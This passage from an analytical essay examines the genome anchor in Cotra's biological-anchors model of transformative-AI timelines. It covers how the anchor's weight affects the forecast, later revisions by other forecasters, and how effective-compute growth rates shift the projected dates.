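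The genome anchor lost so little because its inputs put most of its estimates well above the range that the test affected. Even with the shortest horizon and roughly the fewest parameters that Cotra allowed, its median would be about 2e30 FLOP, 2,000 times the highest total affected (1e27). To get below 1e27, the model would also have to run at about 5e12 FLOP per subjective second, only about five times the speed of a mouse's brain.

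If a hypothesis's credibility falls in proportion to the probability it loses, the test would lower a weight of 10 percent by less than half a percentage point. No company had been in a position to try anything like the genome anchor's training run, so the absence of a result was almost no evidence about it. Cotra had to rely on indirect evidence, such as the lack of success with meta-learning.

### How little the weight affects the forecast

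The genome anchor's median is only one order of magnitude below that of the medium-horizon network, which has three times its weight. Half of the genome anchor's distribution lies below 3e33 FLOP, so its 10 percent weight adds 5 percentage points to the probability that 3e33 FLOP is enough. If Cotra had given that weight to the medium-horizon network instead, it would still add some points, because part of that network's distribution also lies below 3e33 FLOP. If 35 percent of the distribution did, for example, the weight would add 3.5 points, and the overall probability would fall by only 1.5 points.

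The median of the combined distribution is also hard to move by changing the genome anchor's weight. A rough check is to place each hypothesis's entire weight at its median and add up the weights, starting with the lowest median. The running total is 5 percent at the lifetime anchor, 25 at the short horizon, 35 at the genome anchor and 65 at the medium horizon. The halfway point is therefore at the medium horizon, and it stays there even if the genome anchor's weight falls to zero and the other weights rise in proportion. The genome anchor would need a weight of about 31 percent to bring the halfway point down to it, and the median would then fall by only one order of magnitude.

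Cotra made similar checks with her full model and told Filan about two of them. When she weighted all the anchors equally, the median date and the probability of transformative AI within 30 years were close to her final results. They were also close when she removed the genome anchor by keeping only the three neural network anchors, weighted equally. The rough calculation gives the same answer, since the halfway point is at the medium horizon in both cases.

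Equal weights considerably changed the probabilities for the next 5 and 10 years. The lifetime anchor is the likely cause, because equal weights triple its share and it is the only hypothesis with a median low enough to affect those probabilities much. Epoch AI puts the model's probability of transformative AI before 2030 at about 8 percent, so a few additional percentage points would be a large change. Open Philanthropy cared most about these near-term probabilities. The genome anchor's weight had little influence on them because its median was too high to reach in that time.

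This may be why the genome anchor attracted so little argument. Cotra said that nearly all the criticism she received was about the weights, but it came from people who thought that the lifetime anchor would be enough or that nothing with less compute than the evolution anchor would work. Those disagreements concern the ends of the range, where moving 10 or 20 percent of the probability has a much larger effect than it does in the middle.

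### Later forecasts

Marius Hobbhahn's lower estimate of the model's speed would reduce the genome anchor's median thirtyfold. He also gave the anchor a weight of 1 percent in all three versions of his forecast, because he found the step from bytes in a genome to parameters in a network implausible. His best-guess version had a median date of about 2036, compared with about 2052 in Cotra's model. The lower genome weight can't explain much of that difference, because the rough calculation still puts the halfway point at the medium horizon with his best-guess weights. The earlier date must come mainly from his other changes, including a slower model and faster algorithmic progress.

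In 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 without announcing a new weight for the genome anchor, but her reasons weaken the case for it. She had come to think that a model could be transformative just by automating most AI research, and that models trained on short tasks might do this without the efficient learning that the genome anchor's long trials were meant to produce. She also gave significant weight to the new possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would need little more than its usual training. She still expected efficient learners eventually, but after AI research had sped up.

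In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the model to include AI that speeds up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. The change came from this feedback effect, and Astral Codex Ten does not mention a different view of the genome anchor.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute kept Cotra's anchors and weights but replaced other inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The tournament had asked about the price of computing, spending on the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms. Of its 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. With Cotra's inputs, the model gave a probability of about 46 percent that the necessary computation would be attainable by 2050. With the superforecasters' median inputs, it gave 35 percent by 2070 and 60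 percent by 2100.

The comparison shows how much the date can move while all the weights stay the same. It doesn't show what the superforecasters thought of the genome anchor, because the tournament had no question about it. The superforecasters' inputs included forecasts for 2024, and Hadshar noted that by 2023, estimates of actual prices and spending had already shown some of these to be wrong, even though the superforecasters had made them two years after Cotra made hers.

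### Growth rates and dates

The 2026 retrospective by Astral Codex Ten similarly reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecasting model's estimates. It doesn't mention the genome anchor.

It attributes the late date mainly to growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computation available multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. The figures come from a 2025 review by John Crox of Davidson's model, for which Crox used data from Epoch AI. Computation for the largest training runs had grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency had tripled each year, so effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the estimated date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

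Astral Codex Ten says that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. Actual growth in computation alone was also 3.6 times a year, so the two figures are easy to confuse. The forecast figure seems too high for most of the period Cotra covered. In Epoch AI's summary, she expected spending to double every two years after 2025, the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and algorithms to double in efficiency every two to three years. Together these give growth of only about 2.4 to 2.6 times a year. She expected spending to rise faster before 2025, which may account for some of the difference.

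A simple calculation shows how much the growth rate matters for the genome anchor. The largest training run of 2020, for GPT-3, used about 1e23 FLOP. To reach 3e33, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 3e10, which takes

log(3e10) ÷ log(3.6) ≈ 19 years, or until about 2039, at 3.6 times a year, and

log(3e10) ÷ log(10.7) ≈ 10 years, or until about 2030, at 10.7 times a year.

The table gives the year in which effective compute would reach each hypothesis's median.

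| Hypothesis | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome anchor | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution anchor | 2052 | 2037 |

The faster growth rate makes the genome anchor's date almost nine years earlier. Choosing between the genome anchor and the medium-horizon network changes the date by about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate. The unexplained gap between Cotra's stated median for the genome anchor and the result of her formula, about 4e34 FLOP, changes the date by only one or two years.

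These dates are simplifications. The calculation of each date uses the median as an exact requirement and a constant growth rate, although Cotra expected prices and budgets to level off eventually. Astral Codex Ten quotes Hobbhahn's similar criticism that the original model used single values for price trends and algorithmic progress instead of a range. The dates also show only when a developer could obtain the computation, without allowing for the time needed to build simulated worlds for years-long trials or to run the trials.

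Algorithmic progress is the most doubtful part of the genome anchor calculation. On the faster path, a run in 2030 would perform only about 5e28 actual operations, and better algorithms would have to make up the rest of the 3e33 FLOP requirement. If Cotra's 2020 price of computation halved every two and a half years, those operations would cost around $27 billion, which a large company could afford. But she assumed that better algorithms could cut the requirement by a factor of a thousand at most, to 3e30 FLOP. At threefold progress a year, algorithms would reach that limit in 2026. After that, only growth in computation would help, and the requirement would be met in 2033 instead of 2030.

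Without such a limit, the largest training runs at the end of 2026 would, on the faster path, be equivalent to about 1e30 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is a hundred times the lifetime anchor's median but less than a thousandth of the genome anchor's. Repeating Cotra's test of budgets already tried would therefore cut the lifetime anchor much more than she did, and would again cut the genome anchor only a little. However, the test is less convincing now because it relies on companies having little to show for their spending. AlphaStar could only play a video game, while the models of 2026 prove major theorems and write most of the code at leading AI companies.
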